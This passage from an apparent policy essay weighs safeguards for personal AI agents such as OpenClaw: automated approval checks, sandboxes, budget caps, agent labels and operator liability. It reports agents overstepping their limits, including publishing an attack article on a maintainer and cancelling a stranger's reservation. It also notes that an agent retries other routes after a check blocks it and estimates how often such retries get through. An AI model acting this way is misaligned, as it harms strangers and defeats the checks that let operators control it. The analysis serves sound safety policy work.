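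Anthropic has chosen to automate the approvals. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated check would review actions on most of its plans, and in October the company said it was extending this to most Claude apps. In Anthropic's own testing, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. The company benefits when agents run longer without interruption, but the result is believable because boredom doesn't affect an automated check.

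When the check blocks a risky action, Claude looks for another route. This is a little worrying because Jha and colleagues found that agents mostly misbehaved after running into an obstacle. Each new route is also checked, but the agent gets several tries. If the check missed 5% of risky actions, and the misses were independent, the chance that at least one of five risky attempts would get through is about 23% (1 − 0.95^5). The check also needs the right information, because a request that cancels a stranger's reservation can look exactly like one that cancels the operator's own.

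### Safer defaults

Safe defaults protect people who never read any guidance, but OpenClaw began with few of them. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, notes that OpenClaw started as a hobby project, launched with limited security controls, and had not gone through extensive security testing. The maintainers have since fixed many flaws, and OpenClaw's *v2026.6.11 Release Notes* (2026) mention "safer admin defaults".

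NVIDIA offers a stricter starting point with NemoClaw, which puts OpenClaw in a sandbox before the agent starts (*What Is the Simplest Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls*, 2026). The agent can write to only two folders and connect only to listed internet addresses. If it tries any other address, the software blocks the connection and asks the operator.

A list of allowed addresses would have done little in the two best-known cases, because it limits which sites an agent can reach but not what it does there. The default list in NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) includes GitHub, so the agent MJ Rathbun could have submitted its code and commented there as before. Bird would have had to approve the gym's address, and would have done so because he wanted to book a class.

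Restrictions hinder legitimate experiments more when the agent needs to explore more. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a similar sandbox, in which the user chooses the folders and internet addresses an agent may use. This works well for an agent that edits one program, but the company admits that sandboxing takes a lot of maintenance because each new capability must be configured. Someone studying how agents search the web would have to approve hundreds of sites or allow them all.

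OpenClaw already holds messages from unknown senders until the operator approves them. It could also protect strangers by holding an agent's first message to anyone new. A rule like this would have held AI Village's email to Rob Pike until someone had reviewed it. It would add little work, since an agent inviting a hundred people to an event would need only one approval for the whole list.

Operators could turn such a default off, and because the program is open source, anyone could remove it. It would still help with operators who have never thought about the problem. Those who turned it off would have made a deliberate choice, which could matter if someone sued them.

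### Hard budget caps

A hard cap stops a service when spending reaches a limit, whereas an alert only sends a message. Zheng and colleagues recommend prepaid credit for this reason, and it works as long as automatic top-ups are off. In October, Willison published a post titled *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*.

Companies have been inconsistent about offering hard spending caps. According to Torii, which sells software for managing other software, OpenAI removed hard caps on its API earlier in 2026 and brought them back on 22 July. Torii adds that each company's cap covers only its own service. In the DN42 case, running out of prepaid credit for the model would have stopped the agent, but the five servers it had rented from AWS would have kept running.

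A cap at AWS would have worked better. The five servers cost roughly $260 a day, so a $100 limit would have shut them down after about nine hours. But a cap based on billing data, which lags by about a day, might have taken effect too late. To stop the servers in time, AWS would have to add up the hourly prices as servers start. It knows those prices in advance, though charges for outgoing data are harder to predict.

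A hard spending cap can stop an experiment overnight and lose unsaved results, or take the operator's own website offline if both share an account. A low default that the operator can raise would avoid most of these problems. Caps also do very little to protect strangers, because antisocial behavior can be cheap. Generating an 1,100-word attack on a volunteer costs far less than any limit an operator would set.

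### Identifiable agents and platform rules

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organizations give every agent its own identity, backed by cryptographic keys, and keep a registry of trusted agents. An organization's systems would refuse any agent not in the registry. This makes sense inside a company, which knows which agents it has deployed. On the open internet, somebody would have to run the registry, and every website would have to decide whether to refuse unlisted agents.

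A simpler version may be enough for hobbyists. MJ Rathbun's profile made it fairly obvious that it was an agent, but Shambaugh had no way to reach the person running it. GitHub's terms have long allowed accounts for automated tasks if a human sets them up and takes responsibility for them. GitHub could add a visible label to these accounts and a button that forwards complaints to that human without revealing their name. Shambaugh's complaint might then have reached the operator the same evening.

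Identification has drawbacks for well-behaved operators. A label makes an agent easy to exclude, and the volunteers at DN42 wasted the resources of one that had introduced itself honestly. Platforms that checked identity documents would shut out people with good reasons to stay anonymous and would hold data that thieves want. Identification also would not help with a stolen account, which the agent in Fedora's bug tracker may have used.

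Limits on what new accounts can do would work without relying on users' honesty. A code host could, for example, let a new account send three unsolicited security reports a week. Christopher Robinson estimated that each report takes two to eight hours to handle, so one account could take up at most 24 hours of maintainers' time a week. But the limit would also apply to human newcomers and to agents like Aisle's that find real flaws, and someone with many accounts could get around it.

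Cloud providers could ask for confirmation by phone before an account rents its first large servers. In the DN42 case, the operator would then have learned of the plan before the charges began. Researchers who rent servers automatically would lose a few minutes the first time and would need a standing exemption after that. Of these controls, phone confirmation seems to offer the most protection for the least trouble, although in the DN42 case it would mainly have benefited the operator.

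### Who would be liable

Guidance would carry more weight if ignoring it could cost the operator money. Three legal standards are relevant:

- Under negligence, people are liable if they fail to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken.
- Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway.
- Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were.

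Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that the choice between negligence and strict liability is one of the main disputes about AI agents. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that if American courts see AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Injured people would then have to prove negligence.

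American courts often describe negligence with a formula from a 1947 case. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose an operator values their time at $30 an hour. Reading an agent's article before it goes out takes five minutes, or $2.50. If one article in 200 would do someone $5,000 of harm, the expected loss is $25 per article, so publishing without reading is negligent. Reading a routine command on the operator's own machine takes ten seconds, or about 8 cents. If one such command in 100,000 would do the same harm to a stranger, the expected loss is 5 cents, so skipping the check is reasonable. The probabilities are invented, but the comparison shows that negligence law could require operators to approve actions that reach other people without requiring them to approve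 every action.

Calo thinks a criminal case would require at least recklessness. Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) quotes him describing this as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead regardless. Few hobbyists would meet such a demanding version of recklessness. He also said that showing a similar incident was predictable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Bird could fairly say in April that he had never heard of an agent removing someone from a waitlist, but an operator who makes the same request today will find that harder to argue.

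The operator is only one possible defendant. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, while companies that host or deploy the models may deserve a share. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) supports the same view with the economic argument that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. This is often the developer, because users typically lack technical expertise and real control over the system.

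This argument is weaker for personal agents. An OpenClaw operator chooses the model, writes the soul document, hands over the credentials and decides whether the agent has to ask. The party that can prevent harm most easily also varies from case to case. MJ Rathbun's operator could have prevented the article by reading it before it was published. In the gym case, the booking company could probably have prevented the removal most easily, by adding the missing permission check. Anthropic could train its models to leave strangers' reservations alone, which would take more work but would protect every gym at once.

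From December 2026, an EU directive makes it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by defective commercial software, but it exempts free, open-source software that people supply outside a business, which may include OpenClaw. Making volunteers pay for what strangers do with a program they gave away would discourage people from publishing such programs. It also would not hold anyone who had modified the program responsible.

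Another obstacle Haykel identifies is how American states divide blame. In 33 states, people who are mostly to blame for their own loss recover nothing, and ten of those states also bar people who are equally to blame. These rules could defeat a claim by an operator like Crane against a supplier, since his company had left a powerful token in a file. They should rarely hurt third parties like Shambaugh or the gym member who lost a place, since neither had done anything wrong.

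### Whether liability would make operators careful

The case for liability starts from another of Haykel's points, that courts struggle to decide what reasonable care means for AI because few accepted standards exist. Published guidance could fill that gap. The Australian Signals Directorate has now told individuals to approve actions that may affect other users, and a lawyer for someone harmed by an unsupervised agent would quote that advice. A court wouldn't have to follow it, but an operator who had ignored it would need to explain why.

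Insurers could then ask about agents before covering a household, as they ask about dogs and swimming pools. Software authors would have a reason to ship safer defaults, because customers would want them. Operators would only need to know that an unsupervised agent could cost them money, and wouldn't have to read 16 pages of documentation.

This works for people who have money and can be found. An operator's expected cost is roughly

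*q* × min(*L*, *A*),

where *q* is the chance that the injured person identifies the operator and wins, *L* is the loss, and *A* is what the operator can pay. Take a loss of $20,000. A named professional with savings and a 50% chance of losing in court faces an expected cost of $10,000. For an anonymous student with $2,000 and a 5% chance of being caught, it is $100, or half a percent of the harm. Raising the damages to a million dollars would not change the student's figure at all.

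The known cases suggest that this is a serious problem. MJ Rathbun's operator has never given a name, nobody knows who ran the agent at Fedora, and the DN42 operator was asking strangers for donations. Many losses, such as a place in a Pilates class, are also too small to sue over.

Liability would fall most heavily on operators like Bird, whom journalists could name because he had told his own story. If people like him stop talking, outsiders will learn less about how agents fail, while anonymous operators carry on as before. Courts could make operators less afraid to speak by treating a prompt, complete report as evidence of care, but operators would have to trust them to do so.

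Legislators could instead place more of the liability on companies that injured people can find, such as model makers, code hosts and cloud providers. Those companies have money and would respond, probably by checking identities, limiting new accounts and refusing risky projects. Hobbyists would then have to follow the guidance to use these services. Careful independent researchers would face the same conditions, and some operators would switch to open-weight models on their own machines, though they would still need accounts elsewhere to reach most strangers.

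Haykel also discusses compensation funds that pay injured people without establishing fault. A small charge on model use could finance one. Such a fund might have paid Shambaugh for his lost time even if no one had identified the operator, but it would have given the operator no reason to read the article before it was published.
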